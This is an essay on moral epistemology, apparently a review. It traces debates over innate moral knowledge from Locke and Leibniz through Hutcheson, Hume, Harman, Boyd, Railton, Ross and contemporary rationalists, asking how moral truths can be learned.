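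Locke also argues that a person can always ask for a reason for a moral rule. Someone who is told for the first time that he should treat others as he would like them to treat him can understand the rule and still ask why. It would be absurd to ask why a thing can't both be and not be. People also give different reasons for the same rule. Asked why we should keep promises, a Christian says that God requires it, and a follower of Thomas Hobbes says that the state will punish us if we don't. An ancient philosopher would have said that breaking our word is beneath human dignity. Locke concludes that moral rules depend on something more basic and so are not innate. But this assumes that innate principles must be self-evident. As the example of Euclidean space showed, a belief could be innate and still need support, or even be false.

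Locke's best-known argument is a dilemma about what it means for a truth to be "in" the mind. If defenders of innate principles mean that people are aware of them from birth, they are wrong, since infants show no sign of it. If they mean that people are born able to come to know them, then everything we learn would count as innate, and the doctrine, Locke says, would be only an odd way of saying what its opponents already believe.

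Locke poses a similar dilemma for those who say that education and custom have corrupted our innate principles. If custom cannot erase the principles, we should find them in everyone. If it can, they should be clearest in children and uneducated people, who are least exposed to other people's opinions. Locke thinks observation refutes both predictions.

Locke also complains that nobody will say what the innate principles are. He then examines a list given by Lord Herbert of Cherbury, an earlier English philosopher, which includes the principle that virtue joined with piety is the best way to worship God. Locke argues that this is false if "virtue" means whatever a country praises. If it means whatever God commands, the principle means only that God is pleased when people do what he commands, which a person could know without knowing what those commands are.

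Locke still believed that there are moral truths. He says that moral rules are as true as the principles of logic, "though not equally evident." They are like the theorem that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles, which is certain although people have to work it out. He distinguishes an innate law, which would be printed on the mind from the start, from a law of nature, which people can discover by using their faculties properly. He thinks the law of nature comes from God's will, so some philosophers would hesitate to call it independent of what *anyone* thinks. But it does not depend on human opinion, and people who have never heard of it would be wrong to deny that it exists.

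Locke can consistently accept a moral law that nobody is born knowing. His confidence in reason is more open to question, since he never produced the demonstration of morality that he said was possible. Later in the *Essay* he gives an example: where there is no property there is no injustice, because injustice is the violation of a right to something. This follows from his definitions, but it doesn't establish who has a right to what.

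### Leibniz's replies

The German philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz answered Locke almost point by point in *New Essays on Human Understanding*, a dialogue he wrote in 1704 that was not published until 1765. In it he gives up the argument from universal agreement. Nearly every nation had taken up smoking within a century, he says, and nobody thinks smoking is innate. In his view, agreement is a sign that a principle may be innate, but the proof has to come from somewhere else.

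Leibniz argues for innate knowledge from necessary truths, which could not have been otherwise. The senses show us only particular cases, and no number of cases can establish that something must be so. The Greeks and Romans always saw night follow day within twenty-four hours, but they would have been wrong to think this happens everywhere, because it doesn't near the North Pole. The theorems of geometry, however, hold there too. Leibniz concludes that the mind must draw necessary truths from itself, though it needs the senses to prompt it.

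Leibniz replies to Locke's dilemma that there is something between being aware of a truth and merely being able to learn it. Memory stores many things we know but are not thinking about, and he suggests that nature could have stored some knowledge there too. He compares the mind to a block of marble. A sculptor can carve Hercules, or anything else, out of a uniform block. But if the block has veins that already mark out the shape of Hercules, Hercules is in a sense innate in it, even though the sculptor still has to work to bring him out. In the same way, innate truths are in us as dispositions.

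Leibniz thinks that we discover innate moral truths by reason and by instinct. Much of morality is innate in the way that arithmetic is, and we have to prove it. Since morality matters more than arithmetic, God has also given us instincts that lead us directly to part of what reason requires, just as we eat because we enjoy it and not only because we need to. Leibniz includes among these the pursuit of joy, the love of parents for their children, a concern for dignity and a general affection for members of our own species. (He thinks that spiders are almost the only animals without this last one.)

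Leibniz can then explain why people with innate moral instincts behave badly. The instincts do not force anyone to act, and passion, prejudice and custom can interfere with them. People eat and drink things that they know will make them ill, by turning their minds away from what they know. If geometry conflicted with our desires as often as morality does, he says, we would argue about Euclid's proofs too. Custom can obscure innate truths but cannot erase them. We should not expect to see these truths most clearly in children, because finding them takes attention, which children give to other things.

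Leibniz's marble analogy lets him avoid the conclusion, in the dilemma, that every truth is innate. He does not count "sweet is not bitter" as innate, because we need the senses to know what sweet and bitter are. But he accepts that all of arithmetic and geometry is innate, including theorems nobody has thought of yet, and he rejects Locke's assumption that whatever we learn is not innate. Euclid's theorem about primes is therefore innate for him, although people have to work it out. He classifies a truth as innate by what proves it rather than by whether we learn it, so his "innate" is close to what philosophers now call a priori. If moral truths are innate only in this sense, Locke can agree with him, since both men think that people can prove moral truths by reasoning, and someone who does so was not born knowing them.

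Leibniz's claim about instincts, that people are born inclined to love their children but would have to learn to love money, is not trivial and could be false. Such an inclination resembles an innate bias more than an innate capacity. To support the claim, Leibniz would need evidence beyond the moral attitudes that adults end up with. For example, he could show that children acquire some norms much more easily than others, as psychologists now try to do. Otherwise he can attribute any agreement between societies to instinct and any disagreement to custom. He says that we can usually tell the two apart, but he doesn't explain how.

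Even if the instincts exist, it is doubtful that they amount to knowledge. Locke said that the desire for happiness is an appetite, not a truth. Leibniz replied that when the understanding expresses an inclination, the result is a practical truth, which is innate if the inclination is. But the understanding could express the inclination as a psychological claim, "People seek joy," or as a moral one, "People ought to seek joy." The psychological claim is true, but having the inclination does not show that the moral claim is. If it did, an innate inclination to mistreat strangers would show that we ought to mistreat them.

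Roinila, in *Common Notions and Instincts as Sources of Moral Knowledge*, gives a more sympathetic reading. He argues that for Leibniz, instinct and reasoning can lead people independently to the same moral knowledge, and that instinct is useful when reasoning would take too long. Someone who meets an animal that seems dangerous does better to act on instinct, even if he misjudges the danger. This example is better evidence that instincts are useful than that they give us knowledge, since the instinct is worth having even when the animal turns out to be harmless. Leibniz calls the instincts aids to reason and says that they would not make morality completely certain without it. For example, a person who loves her children by instinct still needs reason to work out what she owes other people's children.

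### Hutcheson's moral sense

Another of Locke's arguments created an opening for a different theory. In *Other considerations concerning Innate Principles, both Speculative and Practical*, the next chapter of the *Essay*, he says that a principle cannot be innate unless the ideas that make it up are too. To be born knowing that parents have a duty to care for their children, you would have to be born with the idea of duty. On Locke's account, that idea requires the ideas of a law, a lawmaker and a punishment, and infants have none of these.

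The Irish-born philosopher Francis Hutcheson accepted this and still thought the source of our moral judgements was inborn. In *An Inquiry into the Original of Our Ideas of Beauty and Virtue* (1725), he argued that people have a moral sense, which makes them approve of some actions and dislike others when they see or hear of them. He said that this does not require innate ideas or knowledge. A child would be born able to approve of kindness, but would get the idea of moral goodness only when she came across a kind act. Such a sense would be the innate conscience missing from the repaired argument's list of sources.

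Hutcheson's main evidence was that our approval does not follow our interests. A fertile field and a generous friend may be equally useful to us, but we admire only the friend. We admire generous people who lived centuries ago in distant countries, though they can do nothing for us. We may also benefit from a traitor while despising him. Hutcheson thought that we approve of benevolence in all these cases. He attributed disagreements between societies to mistakes about which actions help people, and to sympathies limited to their own country or sect. That gives him a reply to Locke's examples, because two people with the same moral sense can reach different verdicts if they disagree about what an action will do.

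The theory is weakest on whether the moral sense detects anything beyond ourselves. In 1728 the clergyman John Balguy objected that, if virtue depends on an instinct, God could have given us a different one, and then different actions would have been virtuous. A realist can answer that cruelty would still have been wrong and our moral sense would have been faulty. But then we need some reason to think that our actual sense isn't faulty. We can check sight by touch, as when we run a hand along a stick that looks bent in water. Hutcheson trusted the moral sense because he thought a benevolent God had given it to us, and someone who doesn't share that belief has to find another way to check it.

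## Whether moral truths can be learned from experience or from other people

David Hume agreed with Hutcheson that moral judgements come from feeling, but denied that the feeling reveals a fact about the act itself. If Hume was right, the argument for innate knowledge is correct to assume that nobody can learn moral truths by observation.

### Hume's gap

In *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1740), Hume asks the reader to examine a wilful murder. He says the reader will find motives, intentions and thoughts, but no further fact that is the murder's vice. The reader finds the vice only by looking inward and noticing a feeling of disapproval. Hume compares vice to colours and sounds, which he says modern philosophers regard as perceptions in the mind rather than qualities of objects. He thinks everyone in every nation has these moral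 feelings, but he finds it absurd to suppose that people have a separate instinct for each duty, because there are too many.

At the end of the section, Hume complains that writers on morality start with claims about what is the case and then switch, without explanation, to what ought to be. He says "ought" expresses a new relation, so these writers need to justify the switch. Suppose Tom is hitting Sam and it hurts. It doesn't follow logically that Tom ought to stop. We could add the premise that people ought not to hurt each other, but then we would need a reason to believe the premise.

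The forum author relied on this gap to rule out observation. But people learn many things that their observations do not entail. A doctor who sees a rash, a fever and white spots inside a child's cheeks can conclude that the child has measles. The symptoms could have another cause, but measles explains them best. If the wrongness of an act helped to explain something we observe, we might learn about wrongness in the same way.

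### The proton and the burning cat

The philosopher Gilbert Harman argued in *Ethics and observation* (1977) that wrongness does not seem to explain anything we observe. He compares two people. A physicist sees a trail in a cloud chamber, a container of vapour that shows the paths of charged particles, and thinks, "There goes a proton." Another person sees some children pour petrol on a cat and set it on fire, and immediately thinks that this is wrong.

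Harman accepts that both people are observing something and that both rely on background beliefs. Even to see that children are burning a cat, you need to know something about children, cats and fire. The difference is in what explains the two people's thoughts. A proton caused the trail, light from the trail reached the physicist's eyes, and his training led him to think of a proton. If his training and expectations explained the thought equally well without a proton, his thought would be no evidence of one.

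In the other case, the burning cat and the observer's moral beliefs seem to be enough to explain why the observer thinks burning the cat is wrong. Saying that it really is wrong adds nothing to the explanation, since the observer would have had the same thought if it weren't. Harman considers the possibility that the children burned the cat *because* it was wrong. Even then, he says, their belief that it was wrong explains their behaviour, and they could have had that belief whether or not it was true.

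Nicholas Sturgeon replied that moral facts often explain what people do. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2009) give his example of Hitler, whose moral depravity helps explain why he ordered the extermination of the Jews. Sturgeon tests such explanations by asking whether the same thing would have happened if the moral claim had been false. If Hitler had not been depraved, he would have had a different character and would not have given the order. If the children had been doing nothing wrong, they would have been doing something other than burning a cat, and the observer would not have condemned it.

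Harman could object that this is the wrong way to apply the test, and that we should instead keep the cat and the fire as they are and imagine that burning cats is not wrong. The observer would still condemn the children. Sturgeon answers that we can apply the test to the physicist in the same way. If we keep the trail and his training as they are, but imagine that physics is badly mistaken and such trails do not come from protons, he will still think he has seen a proton. So both observations fail the test when it is applied this way, just as both pass when it is applied the first way.

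This is a good defence against Harman, but it isn't evidence that moral facts exist. Suppose a ship's captain thinks that black clouds are an evil omen. If we assume that omens exist and depend on clouds, then without the omen there would have been no black clouds, and the ship would not have sunk in the storm. The omen passes Sturgeon's test because of that assumption. Sturgeon can accept this because, according to Cline in *Moral Explanations, Thick and Thin*, he objects only that Harman's argument persuades nobody who is not already a moral sceptic.

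We can also often take the moral word out of the explanation. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2022* (2022) mentions another of Sturgeon's examples, Midshipman Woodworth, who led a failed attempt in 1847 to rescue settlers trapped by snow in the Sierra Nevada. A historian explained the failure by saying that Woodworth was no good. A sceptic could say instead that Woodworth was boastful and timid, which explains the failure without implying that these traits are bad. The realist can answer that being no good *consists* partly of being boastful and timid, so both explanations are true. Harman himself points out that we can have evidence about the average American, although the average American never causes anything we see. But the realist's answer works only if the realist can say which natural facts moral facts consist of.

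### Learning that slavery is bad

In *How to Be a Moral Realist*, Boyd (1988) proposes an answer, using health as a model. Health is a cluster of things, such as strength, appetite and resistance to disease, that tend to occur together because each supports the others or because the same bodily processes maintain them. Boyd calls this a homeostatic cluster. Health has no neat definition. Doctors have to find out what belongs in the cluster, and some cases will always be borderline.

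Boyd thinks goodness is a cluster too. Besides food and medicine, people need friendship, cooperation, control over their own lives, art and recreation. Meeting one of these needs in moderation usually helps meet the others. Mutual respect, education and democracy help hold the cluster together. An action or policy is good to the extent that it promotes the cluster or the things that sustain it. The word "good" refers to this cluster because the cluster has long influenced what people call good, even if none of them could define it. In the same way, people used the word "water" to refer to H2O long before anyone knew any chemistry.

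If Boyd is right, people can study goodness as they study other facts about human beings. Boyd asks what plays the role in ethics that observation plays in science, and his answer is "Observation". He includes observing our own feelings and using sympathy to understand other people's. He says that only after the first experiments with democracy could people see how morally peculiar slavery was. He doesn't work through the example, but someone might learn that slavery is bad as follows:

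1. She knows from her own life, and from watching other people, that hunger, beatings and the loss of a child are bad for people.
2. Slaveholders tell her that slaves are different, because they are content and could not manage their own affairs.
3. She finds evidence against this. Democracies show that people without noble birth can govern themselves. Slaves risk their lives to escape. Frederick Douglass, who escaped in 1838, goes on to edit a newspaper.
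4. She also learns how the needs are connected. Douglass's master had stopped his wife from teaching the boy to read, because he thought that a slave who could read would no longer put up with being a slave.
5. She concludes that slavery frustrates almost every need in the cluster and damages the education and respect that hold it together. According to Boyd, that is what it is for something to be bad, so she has learned that slavery is bad.

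To learn that slavery is *unjust*, she would also need an account of justice. Boyd thinks justice can be explained in terms of the good, but does not try to explain it that way in the paper.

Boyd's account of moral learning gives human nature an important role. Inquiry can correct our beliefs only if some of them are roughly right to begin with. Boyd thinks chemistry met this condition partly by luck, because the seventeenth-century chemists who guessed that matter is made of particles had no reliable method. Luck mattered less in ethics, since evolution and basic human psychology help explain why people can recognise many of their own and other people's needs. This requires an innate capacity but no innate moral beliefs, such as the belief that slavery is bad. Boyd cites Locke in support.

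Boyd can also explain why moral disagreement lasts so long. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on moral epistemology, if moral facts are very complex empirical facts, disagreements about them may persist for the same reason that disagreements about complex scientific questions do. Boyd adds that people can be badly wrong about where morality comes from and still learn a lot about it. Before Darwin, biologists thought God had designed every organism, but they still learned a great deal of anatomy.

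The last step in the slavery example is the weakest. Lenman (2013), in *Science, Ethics and Observation*, imagines bringing Plato and Aristotle to the present. Aeroplanes and modern medicine would impress them, because they already knew how hard it is to fly or to cure diseases. The abolition of slavery would not impress Aristotle, who approved of slavery, and the spread of democracy would appal Plato. If people had instead come to like slavery more and more, they would now call that progress. Lenman concludes that the history of morality doesn't support our moral beliefs the way the success of science supports our scientific ones.

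This is a little unfair to Boyd. Aristotle defended slavery partly by claiming that some people can't deliberate, and Douglass's career is evidence against that. But Aristotle could admit his mistake and still ask why a good society has to meet everyone's needs and not only its citizens'. Many slaveholders knew they were making their slaves miserable. Lenman thinks that once we have settled which natural property goodness is, the rest is a matter for science. Observation can inform our choice of property but can't settle it. *Good on Twin Earth* makes a related point about Boyd's comparison of moral words with scientific ones. We let chemists correct our beliefs about what water is, but we revise our view of what is good when our moral theory changes.

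Horgan and Timmons (1996), in *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step*, argue that treating moral words like scientific ones leads to relativism. They imagine that human needs regulate our use of "good", while strict rules regulate its use on another planet, Moral Twin Earth. People there use the word as we do, to praise things and to decide what to do. If "good" refers to whatever regulates its use, then when we say that breaking a certain promise would be good and they deny it, we are talking about different things and don't disagree, although most people think we do.

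*A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* replies that critics usually overlook part of Boyd's theory. For Boyd, a word refers to a property only if contact with that property tends, over time, to make what people say with the word true of it. The critics would have to show that the strict rules have this effect on what the people of Moral Twin Earth say, not just that the rules influence how they talk. This makes the example harder to set up, but it doesn't explain what we should say if someone succeeds.

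### Unrest as evidence

In *Moral Realism* (1986), Peter Railton describes how societies might learn about morality without anyone setting out to study it. He begins with Lonnie, a dehydrated traveller. Milk would make Lonnie feel worse and water would make him feel better, whatever he believes or wants (Atheist Ethicist blog, 2016). If he tries both, he can learn to choose water.

Railton thinks something similar can happen to societies. He identifies what is morally right with what people would rationally approve of if they had full and vivid information and counted the interests of everyone affected equally. When a society ignores a group's interests, the group's members become discontented. They may resist, and this pressures the society to take their interests into account.

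Slavery in the British Empire fits this description quite well. In December 1831, tens of thousands of slaves in Jamaica rebelled. The rebellion and the colony's brutal suppression of it helped turn British opinion against slavery, and in 1833 Parliament passed an act to abolish it in most of the empire. On Railton's account, the injustice of slavery helped cause the revolt, and so helped cause people to believe that slavery was unjust. If so, the moral fact helps explain the belief, which is the connection Harman said was missing.

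But a revolt can teach people that slavery is dangerous without teaching them that it is unjust. The act of Parliament that abolished slavery led to large payments to the slaveholders and none to the slaves. Discontent is also a poor guide to injustice. Animals and small children cannot rebel, however badly people treat them. The southern American states seceded in 1860 and 1861 because they feared losing their slaves, and this caused far more upheaval than any American slave revolt. To decide whose discontent is a sign of injustice, we have to know that the slaves' interests count as much as the slaveholders'. Railton builds equal treatment of interests into his definition of what is right, but the unrest doesn't show that the definition is correct.

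### Seeing wrongness and feeling pain

Some philosophers, including Robert Audi, think that people can literally perceive that an act is wrong. Birdwatchers see that a bird is a wren without first listing its features, and a person with a good moral education may see that burning a cat is wrong just as directly. Harman allowed that we can "see" wrongness in this sense. The question is whether we can learn moral truths this way or must already know them to see that an act is wrong.

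In early modern Paris, crowds burned cats alive at midsummer bonfires for entertainment. They saw and heard the same things as the person in Harman's example. If she sees that the burning is wrong because she already believes that cruelty to animals is wrong, she can learn by perception that this act is wrong, but she must have got the general belief from somewhere else. A defender of moral perception can reply that she doesn't need the general belief, because she may just have learned to respond to cruelty through practice, as birdwatchers learn to recognise wrens. But the crowds had also learned to respond to cruelty, by laughing at it. If she wonders which response is right, she has the same difficulty as Hutcheson, because she can't find out whether the cat's suffering matters by looking at the cat again.

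We may learn that pain is bad by feeling it. Someone who burns their hand doesn't seem to need any moral education to know this. Neil Sinhababu has argued that we can discover the goodness of pleasure in a similar way, by attending to how it feels. If this is right, people learn at least one fact about value from experience, and the argument for innate knowledge wrongly rules that out.

A sceptic will say that you learn from the burn only that you dislike the pain. Some people with brain damage say that they feel pain but don't mind it, which suggests that the sensation and the dislike are distinct. If so, it is unclear whether the sensation is bad in itself. The realist can answer that intense pain is bad for a person who minds it, regardless of anyone's opinion. This is plausible, but it doesn't establish a moral requirement. A torturer uses pain because he knows it is bad for his victim.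 He also needs to know that the victim's pain gives *him* a reason to stop, and that this reason outweighs the value of the information he hopes to get. He would not learn either of these things by feeling pain himself.

### Taking someone's word for it

People learn most of what they know from others. You can learn from an atlas that the Nile flows north, without seeing the river. But if a woman says that eating meat is wrong, and that she doesn't know why but a reliable friend told her so, many people would find her belief odd. Sarah McGrath argues that this is a puzzle for moral realists. If there are objective moral facts, and some people know more of them than others do, it is unclear why we shouldn't defer to those people as we defer to geographers.

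The puzzle is about moral claims that someone accepts purely on trust. It doesn't arise when a doctor warns a colleague about a dangerous drug, because she is telling him a medical fact, and he can see for himself why it matters.

Alison Hills discusses a similar case, in which a trustworthy friend tells Eleanor that eating meat is wrong and Eleanor takes her friend's word for it. Hills thinks that Eleanor can know it is wrong but lacks moral understanding, which includes being able to explain why eating meat is wrong and to apply the explanation to new cases. Eleanor would not know what to think about eating eggs or wearing leather, for example, unless she asked her friend again. Hills also thinks that an act deserves moral credit only if the person does it for the reasons that make it right. If Eleanor gives up meat because her friend said she should, she isn't responding to the suffering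 of animals.

Hills's critics think she undervalues getting the right answer. Paulina Sliwa points out that people often ask their friends for moral advice, and that there is nothing wrong with this. A manager who dislikes one of her staff may do well to ask a colleague whether she is treating him fairly, because she has good reason to distrust her own judgement. David Enoch, a non-naturalist realist, argues that refusing to defer can itself be wrong. If you know a friend is better than you at judging whether a war is just, and you ignore her to work it out yourself, you are risking other people's lives to improve your own understanding. Enoch's argument is convincing when the stakes are high and you know your friend's judgement is better than yours.

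It is often difficult to know whether a moral adviser is reliable, however. McGrath notes that we can check a weather forecaster's record by seeing whether it rained, but we can usually check a moral adviser's record only against our own moral judgements. A young man in a society that accepts slavery might choose the adviser whom everyone respects most, and be told that slavery is fine. He can still check whether the adviser knows the facts, considers both sides and has nothing to gain, which would rule out an adviser who owns slaves. But in an isolated society where nobody has ever doubted slavery, every adviser would tell him that it is fine.

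Moral testimony can give people knowledge, even if it doesn't give them understanding, but it can't explain how the first person to have that knowledge got it.

### Which realists can appeal to observation

Naturalists such as Boyd and Railton can reject the premise that morality is unobservable, because they think moral facts have effects in the world. As Lenman argues, they still need something besides observation to show they have chosen the right natural facts. Their view also depends on human psychology being as they expect. Boyd admits that his account makes controversial and optimistic claims about human beings. If our needs conflicted much more than he thinks, there might be no single cluster of properties for "good" to refer to.

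Another objection, which Boyd acknowledges, is that if moral judgements are ordinary factual judgements, a perfectly rational person could accept them without being motivated to act on them. A slaveholder could learn that slavery is bad, just as he might learn that cotton is bad for the soil, and see no reason to stop. Many realists think that moral requirements give everyone a reason to act, whatever they want. A naturalist has to explain where that reason comes from or deny that everyone has one.

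Most non-naturalists accept that we cannot observe moral facts. Bartle (2022), in *Defending Normative Realism Against Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, says that we can see someone being murdered but cannot see that the murder is wrong, because wrongness is an abstract property. A non-naturalist might say that we perceive wrongness by perceiving the suffering or deceit that makes an act wrong, but we would then already have to know that suffering and deceit make acts wrong, which on this view we can't have learned by looking.

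Bartle thinks that we know moral truths a priori, as we know that 2 + 3 = 5. Harman did not think the comparison with mathematics helped much. Nobody can see the number 12 either, he says, but physicists need mathematics to explain what they observe, so their observations support it indirectly. They never need a moral principle for that. If he is right, non-naturalists have to show that reason can discover moral truths without even the indirect help from observation that mathematics gets.

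## Whether reason can find moral truths without inborn knowledge

Most non-naturalists are moral rationalists, meaning they think people can know at least some moral truths a priori. If they are right, the repaired argument for innate knowledge fails, because its fourth premise is that nobody can work moral truths out. *The many moral rationalisms* (2018) distinguishes this view from the psychological view that reason is the source of moral judgement. A boy might first condemn cruelty because seeing it upsets him, and only years later see, by thinking about it, that it is wrong. His judgement started as a feeling, but he would now have a justification that doesn't depend on it.

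### A priori knowledge that people have to learn

A moral truth, like Euclid's theorem about primes, might be knowable a priori even though people have to learn it. In *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, the Scottish philosopher W. D. Ross (1930) explains how people might learn such truths. He writes about prima facie duties, his term for considerations that count for or against an act but can be outweighed. If you have promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose, but could prevent a serious accident by not turning up, you should break the promise, even though it is still a reason to go.

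Ross thinks it is self-evident that having promised to do something is a moral reason to do it. He means that a person with "sufficient mental maturity" who thinks carefully about the claim can see that it is true without proof, as she can with an axiom of mathematics. This doesn't require that babies know it or that everyone sees it on first hearing. A child finds that two matches and two more make four, then that two balls on a wire and two more make four. By reflecting on such cases she comes to see that two and two *must* make four. From then on, her belief doesn't rest on the matches. If she puts two drops of water next to two others and gets one puddle, she will conclude that the drops ran together, not that two and two sometimes make one.

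Ross says we learn moral principles the way we learn arithmetic by counting matches. A girl sees that she ought to return a bicycle because she promised to, and later that she ought to feed a neighbour's rabbit because she promised to. When she is old enough to think in general terms, she sees that any promise creates a prima facie duty. The comparison is weakened by the fact that everyone who counts two matches and two more gets four, whereas the girl's first moral judgements may depend on what her parents praised. If they had taught her that promises to foreigners don't matter, she might have generalised from that.

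Immanuel Kant gave a similar account of some of our most general concepts. In a 1790 reply to Johann August Eberhard, a follower of Leibniz, he wrote that his *Critique of Pure Reason* "admits absolutely no implanted or innate representations". He said we acquire all our concepts, even those, such as cause and substance, that the senses cannot give us. He called the way we get these concepts original acquisition, a term from the theory of property. For example, the first person to occupy unclaimed land acquires it without getting it from a previous owner. Similarly, the mind gets the concept of substance from its own activity, not from the things it perceives.

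Vanzo, in *Leibniz on Innate Ideas and Kant on the Origin of the Categories*, describes how this might work. A child's senses prompt her to judge that the ball is red and the dog is wet. These judgements have the same form, since each ascribes a property to a thing. By reflecting on that form, she arrives at the idea of something that has properties but is not a property of anything else, which is Kant's concept of substance. She needs some experience to begin, but it can be any experience.

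Kant admits that whatever makes us form these concepts and not others is innate. Vanzo argues that the concepts are therefore innate for Kant in the same sense as for Leibniz, because we are born disposed to form them once experience begins. On this reading, Kant was rejecting the German philosopher Crusius's view that God plants ready-made concepts in the mind. Vanzo includes virtue among the concepts we are disposed to form. This is a limited concession to the moral nativist, since a child who is bound to form the concept of virtue may still not know whether it is virtuous to obey a cruel master.

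### Three accounts of how we know that torture for fun is wrong

Ross and Kant explain how someone could come to have a priori knowledge, but not what justifies it. Rationalists disagree about the justification, even for a claim as simple as "it is wrong to torture someone for fun."

Robert Audi thinks that understanding a self-evident moral claim is enough to justify believing it. *On Audi's Marriage of Ross and Kant* describes his view as like Ross's, on which there are many self-evident moral truths that we can know by intuition. Audi has said more than Ross did about the kind of understanding we need. Besides knowing what the words mean, we have to be able to apply the claim to cases and tell it apart from similar claims. A small child may think that torture is a rough kind of teasing. When she is older, she knows that it means deliberately causing terrible suffering, and that "for fun"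 excludes both the surgeon who has run out of anaesthetic and the interrogator who wants information. Audi thinks that she is then justified in believing that torture for fun is wrong, and that if she believes it because she understands it, she knows it.

In *Ethical Intuitionism* (2005), Michael Huemer argues that if something seems true to you, you have some justification for believing it unless you have a reason to doubt it. He applies this to morality as well as to sight and memory. When you think about torturing someone for fun, it seems wrong before you have any argument that it is, and this is a moral intuition. If you have no good reason to distrust the intuition, you are justified in believing that torturing someone for fun is wrong.

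The intuitions Huemer relies on can be misleading. Two lines of equal length can look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, and we stop trusting our eyes once we have measured the lines. Intuitions can also conflict. It seems wrong for a doctor to kill a healthy patient and use his organs to save five others, but it also seems that five deaths are worse than one, so we have to decide how much weight to give each intuition. Huemer's account also gives some justification to a slaveholder to whom slavery seems permissible, though Huemer can reply that the slaveholder has good reason to distrust this intuition because he profits from slavery.

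Others think the concept of wrongness itself guarantees that torture for fun is wrong. Christopher Peacocke begins with simpler concepts, such as "and". Someone who accepts that it is cold and wet, but sees no reason to accept that it is cold, does not have this concept. Anyone who has it is entitled to infer that it is cold, without evidence that such inferences work. Peacocke argues that our basic moral principles similarly derive from what it takes to have moral concepts. On this approach, a person who understood everything about torture for fun and saw nothing wrong with it would not fully grasp what "wrong" means.

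Cuneo and Shafer-Landau (2014), in *The moral fixed points*, defend the most detailed version of this idea. They think concepts are abstract ways of thinking about things, which exist whether or not anyone uses them, and that each concept has an essence that makes it the concept it is. On their view, part of the essence of "wrong" is that it applies to anything that counts as torturing someone for fun. They call truths of this kind moral fixed points. Their other examples include that it is wrong to humiliate people simply for pleasure, and that there is some moral reason to help people in distress if helping is very easy and requires very little sacrifice.

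They limit these claims to beings like us in worlds like ours. If people came back to life shortly after being killed, for example, killing them for recreation might not be wrong. With that qualification, they give four signs that a claim is a conceptual truth, and the claim about torture appears to have all of them:

- If it is true, it could not have been false.
- It helps to define the subject. A code that permitted torture for fun, and everything else on their list, would not be a *moral* code.
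- People who understand it find its denial bewildering.
- They can know it just by understanding the concepts involved.

These signs are evidence but not proof. Conceptual truths also don't have to be obvious. Until 1963 many philosophers thought knowledge was justified true belief, but the case of the friend's slip of the tongue shows that it isn't. If this is a conceptual truth, people who had used the concept of knowledge all their lives needed an example to see it.

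One could still worry that a truth about the concept of wrongness tells us only about our concept, not about torture. In *The Moral Universe* (2024), Bengson, Cuneo and Shafer-Landau answer that the moral status of some kinds of act is part of what those acts are, so there are essential moral facts as well as conceptual truths. The book focuses on what morality is like and why it has authority, and they leave other questions for a second book, *Grasping Morality*.

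### Disagreement among people who understand the claim

If understanding a moral claim is enough to see whether it is true, it is odd that people who seem to understand the same claim disagree about it. According to Ross, Moore thought we can see immediately that an act is right if and only if it produces the most good, but Ross thought this principle was false. Suppose keeping a promise to one man would produce 1,000 units of good for him, while breaking it would produce 1,001 units for someone else. Under Moore's principle, you should break the promise, but Ross thought you should keep it.

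A utilitarian can reply that breaking promises weakens people's trust in one another, so the totals would not be this close. Ross answers that we can increase the second man's benefit until it just outweighs the loss of trust. He also imagines two men dying alone together. If one breaks a promise to the other, no one else's trust will be affected, but Ross doesn't think this cancels the duty to keep it.

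Moore and Ross both knew what "right" means, but at least one of them was mistaken about what is self-evident, and he had no way to tell that his own conviction was wrong. Ross admits that he cannot prove his principles to readers who don't find them self-evident, and can only ask them to think again.

Some moral disagreements are less of a problem for rationalists because they come from bias or from disputes about non-moral facts. For example, a murderer awaiting execution is badly placed to judge capital punishment. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on moral epistemology points out that two people who agree that the death penalty deters nobody can still disagree about it, because one thinks some crimes deserve it.

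Some philosophers defend moral intuitions by appealing to how people compare and correct them together, rather than to any one person's insight. This defense is stronger when those people have different interests and experiences. It would be much weaker in an isolated slaveholding society where everyone's intuitions about slavery agree.

The claim about torture is much safer, since hardly anyone would defend torturing people for fun. But error theorists deny that it is *wrong*, because they deny that anything is. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau say that an error theorist suffers from a "conceptual deficiency". He could have this deficiency without being confused about moral concepts, if an argument has impressed him so much that he fails to acknowledge what follows from those concepts. Similarly, it is hard to see how there could be no numbers while we are thinking about 2 + 3 = 5, but a clever argument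 can make us wonder whether there are any.

Evers and Streumer (2016), in *Are the Moral Fixed Points Conceptual Truths?*, deny that error theorists have any conceptual deficiency. Someone can know which women people accused of witchcraft, and what they thought a witch could do, without believing that there were any witches. In the same way, an error theorist can predict as well as anyone which acts people will call wrong. He can even agree that *if* anything is wrong, torture for fun is. But he rejects the assumption that anything has the property these people are talking about. If failing to acknowledge that assumption counts as a deficiency, then calling him deficient means little more than that Cuneo and Shafer-Landau think he is mistaken.

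Huemer has an easier answer to error theorists, because torture for fun usually seems wrong to them too. They therefore need an argument strong enough to defeat that intuition. Many people will be more confident that such torture is wrong than of any premise in an argument for error theory.

### Whether conceptual truths can guide action

Few people need philosophy to conclude that torturing someone for fun is wrong. But torturers usually have some other purpose, such as getting a confession, and that conclusion doesn't settle whether torture for such purposes is wrong.

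Cuneo and Shafer-Landau's list includes more demanding claims, such as that it is wrong to impose severe burdens on people only because of their physical appearance. By this standard, someone who enslaves people only because their skin is dark acts wrongly. But most slaveholders gave other reasons, such as that their slaves could not manage their own affairs. Rosen's ancient slaveholder, whose slaves are prisoners of war, doesn't care what they look like. We could add to the list that it is wrong to enslave prisoners of war, but Aristotle seems to have had the concept of wrongness, and he thought that some slavery was just. The more a claim requires of us, the harder it is to believe that anyone who rejects it has a poor grasp of a concept. In *The Moral Fixed Points*, Ingram doubts that there are any substantive moral conceptual truths.

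Ross's self-evident principles cover much more, including duties to keep promises, make up for past wrongs, return favours and avoid harming people. However, he thinks we can never work out from them for certain what to do. Most acts have some features that count for them and others that count against them, and there is no further principle for weighing these against each other. He compares this to judging a poem. We can see that one line is beautiful and another is clumsy, but we don't deduce from this how good the poem is. He claims only that we are more likely to do our duty if we think about it first.

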